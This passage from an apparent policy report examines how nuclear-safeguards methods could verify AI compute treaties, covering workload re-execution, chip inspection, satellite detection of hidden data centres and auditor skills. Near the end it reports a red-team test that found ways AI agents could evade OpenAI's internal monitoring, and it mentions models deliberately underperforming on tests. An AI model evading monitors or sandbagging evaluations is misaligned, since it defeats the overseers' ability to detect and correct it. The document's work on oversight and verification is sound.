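| 5 | 0.00006% | one every 19 months |

Nuclear accountants face the same choice when they decide how much missing plutonium should trigger an alarm. Rounding differences probably don't follow a neat bell curve, so an inspectorate would have to rely on test results more than on these percentages. It would also have to test dishonest jobs, such as running a model with slightly altered weights, to see how many pass. Cankaya cites DiFR, a statistical method that can detect when an operator has stored a model's weights at lower precision than it declared.

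A wide tolerance would let an operator hide more data in these discrepancies. Unlike the error in weighing plutonium, however, rounding differences are predictable. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce a result exactly if the operator records:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together.

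Only the last of these varies during normal service, and it is a single number. Operators would also have to avoid calculations in which the order of addition depends on chance timing. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small open model, Qwen3 4B, in software that does not need an identical chip, though he has not optimised it for speed. If this works for the largest models, inspectors could set the tolerance to zero, which no nuclear laboratory can do.

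### The cost of re-running 0.1% of workloads

Suppose inspectors re-ran 0.1% of all the work at a site with 100,000 chips. If re-running a job took as much computing as the original, they would need

0.001 × 100,000 = 100 chips

working continuously. Three parties would each repeat every sample, which makes 300 chips, or 0.3% of the site. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, these would cost roughly $9 million, compared with $3.1 billion for the site's own chips. If exact reproduction needed ten times as much computing, the room would need 3,000 chips, or 3% of the site. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system that costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and preferably below 1%.

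Inspectors would usually need far fewer checks, because random sampling works as well here as it does for counting chips. After 3,000 checks with no failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records were false. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips would answer about 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per chip. At that rate, one chip could process 3,000 requests in about 51 minutes. A real re-run would be slower, since a large model needs several chips to hold its weights, but it would still take very little computing power.

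Confidence also grows over time. After 90 days, inspectors would have made 270,000 checks. If all were clean, at most about 0.001% of the period's records would be false. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is roughly the work of one chip, if the false jobs are no larger than the others.

Sampling training takes more computation. In a run on 32,000 chips with ten-second steps, one step takes 320,000 chip-seconds, so 100 chips would need about 53 minutes to repeat it. They would have to start from the model's exact state before that step. If the operator saved the model's state only every 100 steps, inspectors might have to repeat 100 steps to check one, which would take the same 100 chips nearly four days. Operators could save the state more often, but that would require more storage.

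Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. They let the operator prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the data. In a test that Cankaya cites, one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The calculation itself should take about 0.4 seconds on the same chip, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. At that rate, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Larger models would need more chips. The proofs also use whole numbers, which makes an AI chip's rounding difficult to reproduce. Cankaya treats the proofs as a second choice until the technique improves.

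### What inspectors tried to do with plutonium from warheads

Nuclear inspectors have also tried to confirm a fact about an object they were not allowed to see. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to place surplus weapons material under IAEA verification. The material's shape and composition were secret, and an ordinary radiation measurement could have revealed them. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) consider the initiative's most notable product to be an attribute verification system with an information barrier.

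An attribute is a property that both sides agree to check, such as whether a container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a set amount. The detector takes a detailed measurement, but the information barrier, which can be electronics or software, shows the inspector only whether the result falls within the agreed ranges. The ranges must be wide enough that a pass doesn't reveal too much about the weapon, but narrow enough that the owner can't substitute other radioactive material.

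The alternative is a template, a set of measurements from a reference item, which inspectors compare with measurements of other items. Checking for an approved AI model is closer to this method. It should be easier than checking warheads, because copies of a model's weights should match bit for bit, while warheads of the same type never give identical readings.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without its system entering use. The partners had worked out possible methods only for plutonium, and had not settled what would make the removal of material from weapons irreversible. Nor had they solved authentication, which means confirming that the equipment measures what it is supposed to. The owner of a weapon wants to approve everything that goes near it, while the inspector wants proof that the owner hasn't rigged the equipment to show a pass. Mayhew and colleagues add that the project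 lost political momentum. No treaty has used other warhead-checking systems, such as CIVET, either.

AI inspectors would face the same authentication problem, but with the advantage that the operator can send identical copies of a record to three sets of computers, so each side can rely on its own. The inspectorate's computers would then handle the operator's weights and customer data in full, so the barrier around the room would have to be almost perfect. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. He also leaves open how to install the computers, supply them with power and load data securely, and whether several data centres should share a room. Sharing would leave fewer rooms to guard, but secret data would have to travel to the shared room.

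The political risk may be greater than the technical one. The Trilateral Initiative had six years, the support of both governments at the start and a much narrower task, and it still did not produce a system that anyone used.

### Examining chips for hidden changes

Inspectors might also want to send some of the chips themselves to a laboratory, because a chip could contain hidden circuits that falsify its reports or leak data. To look for them, technicians would remove the packaging, strip away the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so software would have to do most of the comparing.

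This destroys the chip. Inspectors looking for 1,000 altered chips among 100,000 would need to check 230, the same number as when looking for dummies. At $31,000 per chip, they would destroy more than $7 million worth of chips at one site, not counting laboratory fees. X-rays can find an extra component without damaging a chip, but may miss a small change to its circuits.

The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference. A nuclear laboratory can buy uranium of certified composition, but the reference for a chip is either the maker's design files or another chip from the same factory. If someone altered the design before production, both would contain the change. Sabotage that alters only the chemical treatment of the silicon might not show up even with a perfect reference.

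Laboratories could more easily examine the simpler parts of Cankaya's design, such as the glass splitters. If operators could swap these without shutting down the system, inspectors could take one away for testing at any time. Chip laboratories could still help investigate a suspicious failure or check that a few sampled chips are the model the state declared, but they couldn't certify that a whole data centre is free of sabotage.

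### Blind samples, custody and duplicate analysis

Mass spectrometers have no use in auditing AI compute, because a calculation doesn't change the isotopes in a chip. The chemists who prepare uranium samples would also have little to contribute. The scanning electron microscopes that IAEA laboratories use to study particles might be useful for examining chips, but the technicians would need different training and software.

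Blind analysis would still be useful, but it makes more sense to withhold the expected answer from the computers doing the re-run than to hide the country's name. Hiding the name is pointless when the laboratory is inside that country's data centre, and even in a shared room the data might reveal their owner. Inspectors should also slip in control samples, as quality managers do in other laboratories. Some would be compliant jobs, and others would contain a known violation, such as an unapproved model with a false label. If the room passed a job with a violation, inspectors would know to trust its clean results less. IAEA staff who run comparisons between laboratories could help design these tests.

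Custody rules would become simpler for the data and harder for the equipment. A sealed bag shows tampering only if someone inspects it carefully, whereas any change to a committed record produces a code that doesn't match. But the commitment can be trusted only if the tap that made it can be, so inspectors would have to keep track of every tap and evaluation computer from the factory onwards. They would also need an equivalent of the check sample taken before an inspection. Wiping the evaluation computers' memory and running a known job before each session would be a reasonable start.

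Duplicate analysis is the most valuable of the three. Nuclear laboratories expect small disagreements, and analysts in Vienna can reconcile them. In an AI evaluation room, both sides' computers have to produce the same result before an answer leaves the room, so duplication protects the operator's secrets as well as improving accuracy. It also gives each side a veto. An operator could make its own computers give a different result whenever a check was about to expose a violation, so the limit on faults would have to apply to both sides, and repeated disagreement would have to count against the side whose equipment caused it.

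An AI inspectorate could also expand its laboratories faster than the IAEA can. Once the two sides had approved a design, they could install more computers in months. Many re-runs would take minutes or hours, fast enough for a timeliness goal of a few days. That goal would be hard to meet with the IAEA's present system of couriers and distant laboratories.

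## Finding data centres that were not declared

Every check described so far depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. A state could avoid all of them by putting unregistered chips in a building it never reported. The IAEA has worked on the same problem since it learned of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, and its record gives some idea of how well an AI inspectorate would do.

### How IAEA analysts judge a state

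The evaluation group for each state uses the state's own reports, the results of inspections and sampling, and any other information that might be relevant to nuclear work, such as commercial satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the state supplies the great majority of this information.

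The group looks for contradictions between these sources. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Iran said there had been no activity at a suspected location during a certain period, but satellite images contradicted this. Baker, who gives both examples, points out that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because it commits the state to details they can check.

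The IAEA relies on field visits, particularly complementary access, and on research at headquarters to detect undeclared steps towards a weapon. Analysts regularly reassess whether a state can now enrich uranium, build a reactor or extract plutonium from spent fuel. An AI inspectorate could similarly assess whether a state has the chips, electricity and engineers for a secret training run.

The backlog of states awaiting the broader conclusion has hardly changed since 2019. That year, the IAEA was still evaluating 62 of the 131 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The figure was 60 of 132 in 2021 and, according to the IAEA, 61 of 137 in 2024.

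### Sorting the open sources

Analysts keep published material in a database called the Open Source Information System. The IAEA has run it since the mid-1990s, when staff searched the web by hand and saved pages as PDFs, as Skoeld, Courbon and Spence (2018), in *OSIS 2.0*, recount. A new version in early 2018 automated much of this work. Krawec describes how it operates:

1. Twice a day, software searches the web for keywords about nuclear materials and technology. It collects news, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, blogs and social media posts, as well as photographs, video and audio.
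2. The software tags each item with the country, the facility, the publisher and the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. It also adds a score that predicts how relevant the item is.
3. The analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards the item and corrects any wrong tags.
4. The IAEA uses the confirmed items in its annual review of the state.

Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this. Krawec proposes a public version for AI, with tags for companies, models and hardware, and rates it as highly feasible because nobody would need a government's permission to build it. Building permits, shipping records and orders for large electrical transformers would probably be the most useful entries for finding hidden data centres.

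AI has also made open sources easier to fake. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada Iturria, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) lists AI-generated information and manipulated satellite images among the risks to the IAEA's work. Analysts can reduce the second risk by buying images of the same place from several satellite operators, but false news reports are harder to check.

Open sources also help the IAEA decide where to ask for complementary access, according to *Open Source Information Analysis to Support IAEA Complementary Access Activities* (Kips, Stern and colleagues, 2017). The IAEA reported that inspectors used this right in 2019 and 2020 at three undeclared locations in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. In May 2025 it assessed that Varamin, Turquzabad and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared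 nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles were still good evidence more than a decade later, but inspectors found them far too late to stop the work.

### Who found the hidden nuclear sites

The IAEA has rarely been the first to find a secret plant. The table summarises the main cases that Baker describes.

| State | What it hid | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
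| Iraq | A weapons programme, partly in buildings next to declared facilities | Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | Plutonium production and suspected related sites | Inspectors found more plutonium processing than declared; American tips pointed to the sites |
| Iran | The Natanz enrichment plant and one other site | Tips from intelligence agencies |
| Iran | The Fordow enrichment plant | Iran reported it after discovering that Western agencies knew |
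| Syria | A reactor at Dair Alzour | Western tips, after Israel had bombed it |

Many accounts credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing Natanz, but Baker is more convinced by the case that American intelligence told the IAEA first. In Syria, the IAEA took several years after the bombing to conclude that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to any of these facilities. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no process for finding undeclared sites that is as thorough as its checks on declared ones.

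The IAEA describes information from third parties as "a very small part" of what it has. Both statements can be true, since one tip with map coordinates may be more useful than thousands of routine reports. Baker's cases are limited, however, because almost all of them involve states without an Additional Protocol in force. He knows of no state that built or ran a secret fuel-cycle plant while under one. That may mean the Protocol deters cheating, or only that the states most likely to cheat have avoided it.

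The United States and China would have strong reasons to watch each other's AI data centres, and both have far better satellites and more spies than any inspectorate could afford. But each would have reason to dismiss the other's accusations, and an intelligence agency might keep a discovery secret to protect a source. The negotiators who designed comprehensive safeguards assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, but this did not happen in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would therefore need its own images and a right to visit suspicious sites, so that it could check tips and give other governments a reason to believe the ones it confirmed.

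### What satellite images show

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. *Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how its analysts use this to recognise AI data centres from above. They look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be the same size and shape, but it seldom has all three.

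Images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides the work into visible stages:

- clearing the site and laying out the halls
- foundations, then the steel frame
- roof and outer walls
- cooling plant and substations
- commissioning.

An analyst may be able to see where the rows of racks will stand, and estimate how many there will be, before the roof goes on. Analysts can also check a company's claims. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork still appeared unfinished in August. The IAEA does much the same when it checks a nuclear plant against its declared design.

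Outdoor equipment remains visible after a site opens. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts could also have counted the turbines in satellite images.

Ordinary images don't show whether the machines inside are running, but thermal cameras might. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across by their heat, which should be enough to pick out a warm roof or a working chiller. In cold countries, a roof where snow doesn't settle is a cheaper clue. But a bank's servers give off the same kind of heat as a forbidden training run, and no satellite can show which chips are under the roof or what they are computing.

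### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's public database is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn. Its analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news report or another database, then look at images. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

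The analysts then count the cooling units and estimate how much electricity the computing equipment can use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, based on a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity.

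Most sites offer no such confirmation. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Estimating chips from power adds more uncertainty. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the date the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would therefore rise from about 840 to 2,300 H100-equivalents, so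 an analyst who had a perfect power figure but guessed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States and mostly opened in 2024 or later, so this figure is not a detection rate. But most owners of the missing sites were not trying to hide them from satellites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the work is extending to China, with a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger.

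These estimates are accurate enough to show that a state has left a very large data centre off its declaration, but they would be little help in finding extra chips at a declared site. If a site actually drew 1,000 MW, an estimate could easily be from about 700 to 1,400 MW, and a hidden hall drawing 45 MW would be too small to distinguish from the error.

### A target of 45 megawatts

The 32,000 older H100-class chips in the earlier example of a forbidden 90-day run would draw about 22 MW by themselves. With servers and cooling included, each would account for about 1.4 kW:

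32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

This is about as much power as 37,000 American homes use on average. The estimate may be slightly low, since the overheads Epoch AI uses for newer equipment would give 47 to 55 MW, depending on how efficient the cooling is.

Even so, the site would be small by the standards of published satellite work. The Federation of American Scientists considers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW may escape notice. At Omaha each cooling tower handled about 30 MW, so two of that size would be enough for the hidden site, and many ordinary factories have two cooling towers.

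The target could also be much smaller. The table shows the other forbidden runs worked out earlier, using the same overhead and an assumed power draw for a newer chip of 1 kW by itself, or 2 kW with its share of servers and cooling.

| Forbidden run | Chips | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 older | 45 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 14,300 newer | 29 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 7,900 older | 11 MW |
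| Same ability after three halvings of compute, in 90 days | 1,800 newer | 3.6 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 320 older | 0.45 MW |

In the last two rows, satellite images would be of little use unless someone had already told inspectors where to look.

### Where a state could hide the chips

A new building on open land would be the worst place to hide a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, which is six to ten times the length of a 90-day run. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land being cleared, and analysts could then buy sharper images of the site. Epoch AI argues that the chillers alone make large data centres hard to hide.

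A disused factory would be a much better hiding place, because it already has a large power supply and people expect to see lorries there. xAI built Colossus in a former appliance factory, which it says it equipped in 122 days. A working factory would provide further cover through its own cooling and electricity use. Some legitimate data centres are already hard to recognise. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

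The best place to hide AI chips may be an ordinary data centre, where a substation, generators and cooling units would arouse no suspicion. A treaty could therefore require states to declare every data centre above a certain power, whatever chips it contained, and to let inspectors visit. The Additional Protocol similarly requires states to report both buildings next to nuclear facilities and factories that make sensitive equipment, even if they hold no nuclear material.

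An underground data centre would still give off heat. If the operator used river water for cooling, 45 MW would warm about one cubic metre of water per second by 10°C, which a thermal camera might pick up. Inspectors would still have difficulty learning what was inside. The IAEA (2026) reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Iran had also not let inspectors see the design of its newest enrichment plant.

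A state might instead divide the chips among several small sites. Ten sites of 4.5 MW would each be much harder to spot, but inspectors would need to find only one to expose the programme. If they had a 50% chance of finding the single large site, the chance of finding each small one would have to be below about 7% for dispersal to help, assuming that the chances were independent:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.07

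If inspectors had only satellite images, their chance of finding a 4.5 MW site inside an ordinary building would probably be lower than that, so dispersal would help the state avoid detection. But more sites would need more staff and suppliers, and so more people who might reveal them. The developer would also have to use low-communication training, which works between distant sites but may be less efficient.

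### Searching a whole country

Satellite images are poorly suited to finding a data centre without leads on its location, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $7.5 million, and cloud would spoil some of the images. The IAEA bought just over 2,800 images in 2025 for all its work.

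Software could do part of the search, although automatic detection of data centres is still mostly an idea. Baker recommends using cheap methods that raise many false alarms to choose locations, then expensive and reliable ones to check them. Suppose a country had 10,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold the chips, and software wrongly flagged 1% of those without data centres. Inspectors would have to rule out about 100 buildings. At five inspector-days each, the average for nuclear field work, this would take about 500 inspector-days. That workload would be manageable, but a government would probably object to 100 visits to buildings without data centres, so analysts would first have to shorten the list with electricity records and trade data.

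### Power and purchases in place of particles

Swipe sampling would not work at a data centre, because AI chips release nothing comparable to the particles from an enrichment plant, which can travel some distance from the building. Baker lists this among the main differences between the nuclear and AI cases. It matters most if a state removes its chips before inspectors arrive. The inspectors might then find an empty hall with an oversized power supply, but they would have no way to tell what had run there.

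Complementary access for AI would therefore have to work differently. At places a state has not declared, the Additional Protocol lets inspectors take environmental samples first, and use other methods only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that can't provide access may offer a neighbouring location or other evidence instead. AI inspectors would need the right to enter the site and look for chips from the start, and the state could not offer a different location instead.

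Short notice would help inspectors. Thirty-two thousand chips fill about 4,000 servers, so an operator with 24 hours' warning would have to remove nearly three servers a minute. Satellites that pass over frequently might photograph the lorries taking them away. The operator could erase the data much more quickly, but any unregistered chips left in the racks would still be a violation, whatever they had computed.

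While it is running, a hidden training cluster should be easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant. A plant with enough centrifuges for one bomb a year can run on well under a megawatt, so the 45 MW site would need at least 45 times as much power. Its chips would also cost roughly $1 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb for complete data centres suggests about $1.5 billion for the whole site.

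Only a few factories could have made those chips, so a register of new chips would show if a large batch had gone missing. The purchases would be harder to trace if smugglers had bought the chips through many small companies, or if the state had bought them before the register began. Even then, the state would need transformers, generators and cooling equipment. Intelligence agencies could watch for those purchases as they already do for nuclear equipment, though data centre equipment has far more innocent buyers.

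How inspectors would find an undeclared site depends on the size of the forbidden run. At 45 MW, they would probably discover a new site during construction, and might find a converted factory through its purchases or a tip. Below about 5 MW, they would have to rely almost entirely on chip records and informants. Better algorithms reduce the power a run needs towards that level, so the search for undeclared sites would probably become less reliable each year unless the chip register had started early.

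### What image analysts would have to learn

IAEA image analysts could analyse images of data centres with little retraining. They already compare images over time, check construction against declarations, and identify power lines, cooling towers and security fences. They also know when to use optical or radar images (radar works through cloud) and how to avoid concluding more than an image supports. The Federation of American Scientists used the same principles to study a Chinese nuclear reactor before applying them to data centres.

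Nuclear analysts lack reference material on data centres. They know what a reprocessing plant looks like, but might not be able to tell an air-cooled condenser from a cooling tower. Confusing the two produced the impossible figure for Fairwater. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. Analysts would also need examples from different countries, because substations usually stand in the open in the United States but are often inside buildings in China and the United Arab Emirates. They would need thermal images of data centres running at known power, and pictures of factories that look like data centres. The Open Source Information System would need new keywords and tags, chosen by people who know the chip trade.

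An inspectorate could collect much of this material during its ordinary work. Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a confirmed cooling capacity in only two cases. Inspectors who visited several hundred declared data centres could compare each satellite image with the meters and the chip count inside, which would give them a far better basis for judging a building they had never entered.

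## Whether nuclear inspectors have the skills, and whether machine-learning auditors could be hired

Image analysts could switch from nuclear plants to data centres fairly easily. The change would be harder for the inspectors who visit sites, because much of their skill is knowledge of nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors "know what should and should not be there", according to Georgia Tech, an American university. They would lack that knowledge of data centres, at least at first.

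An AI inspectorate would also need machine-learning specialists. They have a different education from nuclear inspectors, and most earn far more.

### Who becomes a nuclear inspector

The IAEA recruits inspectors at grade P3, the middle of the UN's five professional grades. Its vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) requires a bachelor's degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with some specialisation in nuclear technology. Applicants also need at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field. They must be able to analyse data and write clear reports in English, but the notice does not require programming skills.

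New inspectors then train for six months. They have traditionally begun with the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which lasted ten weeks when the IAEA described it in its *Bulletin*. They have a mentor for their first year, and a more experienced colleague supervises their first inspections.

The IAEA's hiring is slow for a field that changes as fast as AI. Applications for the 2025 notice closed that June and training ran from March to August 2026, so a successful applicant could start inspecting nearly 15 months after applying. The IAEA had advertised the same job in spring 2024, which suggests that it recruits about once a year. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, says that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

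In 2016 the IAEA was receiving about 250 applications a year and hiring 15 to 25 people, and it had around 385 designated inspectors from about 80 countries. Initial contracts run for three years, and the IAEA normally limits a tour of service to seven. Hiring 25 people a year for seven years each would produce only 175 inspectors, so many must have stayed longer or become inspectors by another route. The IAEA's job notice *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)* describes one such route. These engineers test new equipment for weaknesses and help on inspections, and they can also serve as inspectors if the Board of Governors approves.

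### A day at a power plant

*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) describes inspectors walking several miles through narrow corridors in protective gear, carrying heavy equipment and often escorted by the operator's staff. At a power plant, the inspector checks the seals on the reactor, then the fresh fuel, the spent fuel and the cameras. The spent fuel pool can hold thousands of assemblies, which the inspector compares with the operator's records.

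Inspecting a nuclear power plant takes about four hours if it goes smoothly and ten if it does not. Inspecting a fuel fabrication plant can take a week. For the yearly inventory at a large facility, the IAEA may send ten inspectors for up to 14 days, a total of up to 140 inspector-days. Conditions can also be harsh. During an inspection in Kazakhstan at −30°C, one inspector kept a radiation detector inside his jacket to stop its display from cracking.

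Inspectors also work at their desks, where they read the background to each visit, review data from remote sensors, write up their findings and join the group that evaluates the state. Some coordinate that evaluation. Much of the job is therefore comparing what people reported with what is there, and auditing a data centre would require the same patience and attention to detail.

### What AI auditors do

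AI auditing is not yet a settled profession. The closest equivalents to inspectors work for government AI institutes and independent evaluators. The British government's AI Security Institute listed its requirements for such staff in a 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. Research scientists need hands-on experience with large language models, must be able to write machine-learning code, and should be able to find flaws in a company's safety claims. Engineers must have built software for machine-learning research. Everyone must know how to direct AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and check their work. The institute sets no minimum degree or years of experience, but it wants a record of good work.

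METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Its evaluators run models on tasks, look for errors in long records of the models' actions, write up the results and deal with companies and regulators, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Applicants may face a coding test, take-home work and a trial of about two days in the office, according to METR's *Careers*.

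The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice, lists duties that include designing evaluations, testing AI systems in real use and checking whether the tests are sound.

Machine-learning auditors judge models and mostly don't verify that a data centre's records are true, which needs another set of skills. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya lists cryptographers, data centre network engineers, hardware security specialists, experts in optical chips and people who program reconfigurable chips, some of whom might come from high-speed financial trading. He was reporting on a workshop of about 40 people, and described the field as tiny and short of talent and money. He also wrote that mainland China had essentially no community of researchers working on verification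 for AI treaties. An inspectorate that hired from today's field would therefore draw its experts almost entirely from one side of a treaty between the United States and China.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

A METR exercise in the summer of 2026 illustrates what auditing AI systems involves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses AI agents in its own work and has a system that monitors them for actions against the company's intentions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested this system from 21 July to 11 August.

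OpenAI gave the researchers access to its internal code and documents and to the monitor's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the monitoring system covered, and whether an agent could disable or evade it. A nuclear inspector asks similar questions about cameras in a fuel store, but the researchers had to find the answers by examining software and talking to the people who made it. Their report for OpenAI was 61 pages long.

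METR's researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, some of which AI agents could have used to avoid monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. Even with deep access, the researchers could not say whether the system missed 6% of this traffic or 25%. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked.

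Two people spent three weeks, or about 30 person-days, examining one software system at a company that had agreed to help. That is six times the effort of an average nuclear verification. Their findings began to go out of date immediately, because they covered the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. A treaty auditor would have to repeat such work often, perhaps at a company that was hiding something.

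Few people have done this kind of test. David Rein, the METR researcher, had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, a rival developer. That exercise, which METR (2026) described in March, also found new vulnerabilities, but none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

### The audit, task by task

Harack and colleagues divide the work between inspectors, who look at buildings and hardware, and assessors, who examine code, data and models in tightly controlled rooms. Most nuclear inspectors would do the inspector's job well but would make poor assessors. The table breaks the audit down further. Its judgments are estimates, because nobody has yet retrained nuclear inspectors for this work.

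| Task | Could a nuclear inspector do it? | What the inspector would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking the register | At once | Practice with the chip tester |
| Checking seals and cameras | At once | Knowledge of normal repair routines |
| Interviewing staff | At once, with a specialist present for technical answers | A sense of which answers are implausible |
| Checking building plans | After months of training | Ability to read power, cooling and network drawings |
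| Checking taps, power meters and other network equipment | After months of training for routine checks | The background to find subtle faults or sabotage |
| Re-running workloads | After months of training for routine checks | The background to explain a mismatch |
| Reading training code | Only with a different background | Years of programming and machine learning |
| Judging model evaluations | Only with a different background | Experience of testing models |

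#### Inventory, seals and interviews

Nuclear inspectors would need little more than a briefing to count chips, since they already check randomly chosen items against a list. They are just as familiar with seals and cameras, though they would have to learn which repairs are routine.

Harack and colleagues note that the IAEA can already interview nuclear staff, but they doubt that interviews would catch a determined cheat. A state could keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusted to lie. Interviews would still be useful for finding contradictions. Nuclear inspectors know how to do that, but they might miss a technical answer that makes no sense. Suppose an engineer said that two halls of chips had exchanged huge amounts of data for six weeks because they were answering customers' questions. A machine-learning specialist would know that this work needs very little traffic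 between separate halls, and would ask what the chips had really been doing.

#### Building plans and network equipment

An inspector who has checked a fuel plant against its drawings already knows how to check a data center against its own. A few months should be enough to learn what a substation, a cooling loop and a network switch look like on paper and in the building. With a checklist, the inspector could also confirm that each tap was in the right place and its seal was intact.

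Checking whether someone has altered the tap itself is a job for a hardware security engineer. Some of the IAEA's instrumentation engineers might be able to learn to do this, because they already look for weaknesses that hostile operators could exploit in equipment. They are probably the agency's most useful staff for an AI audit.

#### Re-running workloads and reading code

If re-execution works as its designers hope, a trained technician could supervise the routine checks. Explaining a mismatch would be harder, because only someone with experience running large models could tell whether it came from a wrong software version, a faulty chip or a false log.

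Reading training code is even further from nuclear work. Suppose an operator declared a job as an evaluation, in which a model answers questions and software scores the answers. If the program also used the scores to adjust the model's weights, it would be a training run. The difference might be a few lines among tens of thousands, and the operator could spread them across several files with innocent names. Someone who had spent years writing such programs would know where to look, but a chemist would not learn this in six months of instruction.

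#### Judging evaluations

A treaty might license a large model only if it passed tests for dangerous abilities. An auditor would then have to decide whether a low score meant the model was safe. The model might have failed because the testers set up the task badly, or it might have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. The AI Security Institute is hiring researchers to study the second possibility, among others.

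The tests also become outdated. METR's best-known measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, is close to its upper limit, and METR is building a replacement. An auditor who learned the tests of 2026 would soon have to learn new ones. Nuclear inspectors rarely have this problem, because the amount of plutonium defined as a "significant quantity" doesn't change from year to year.

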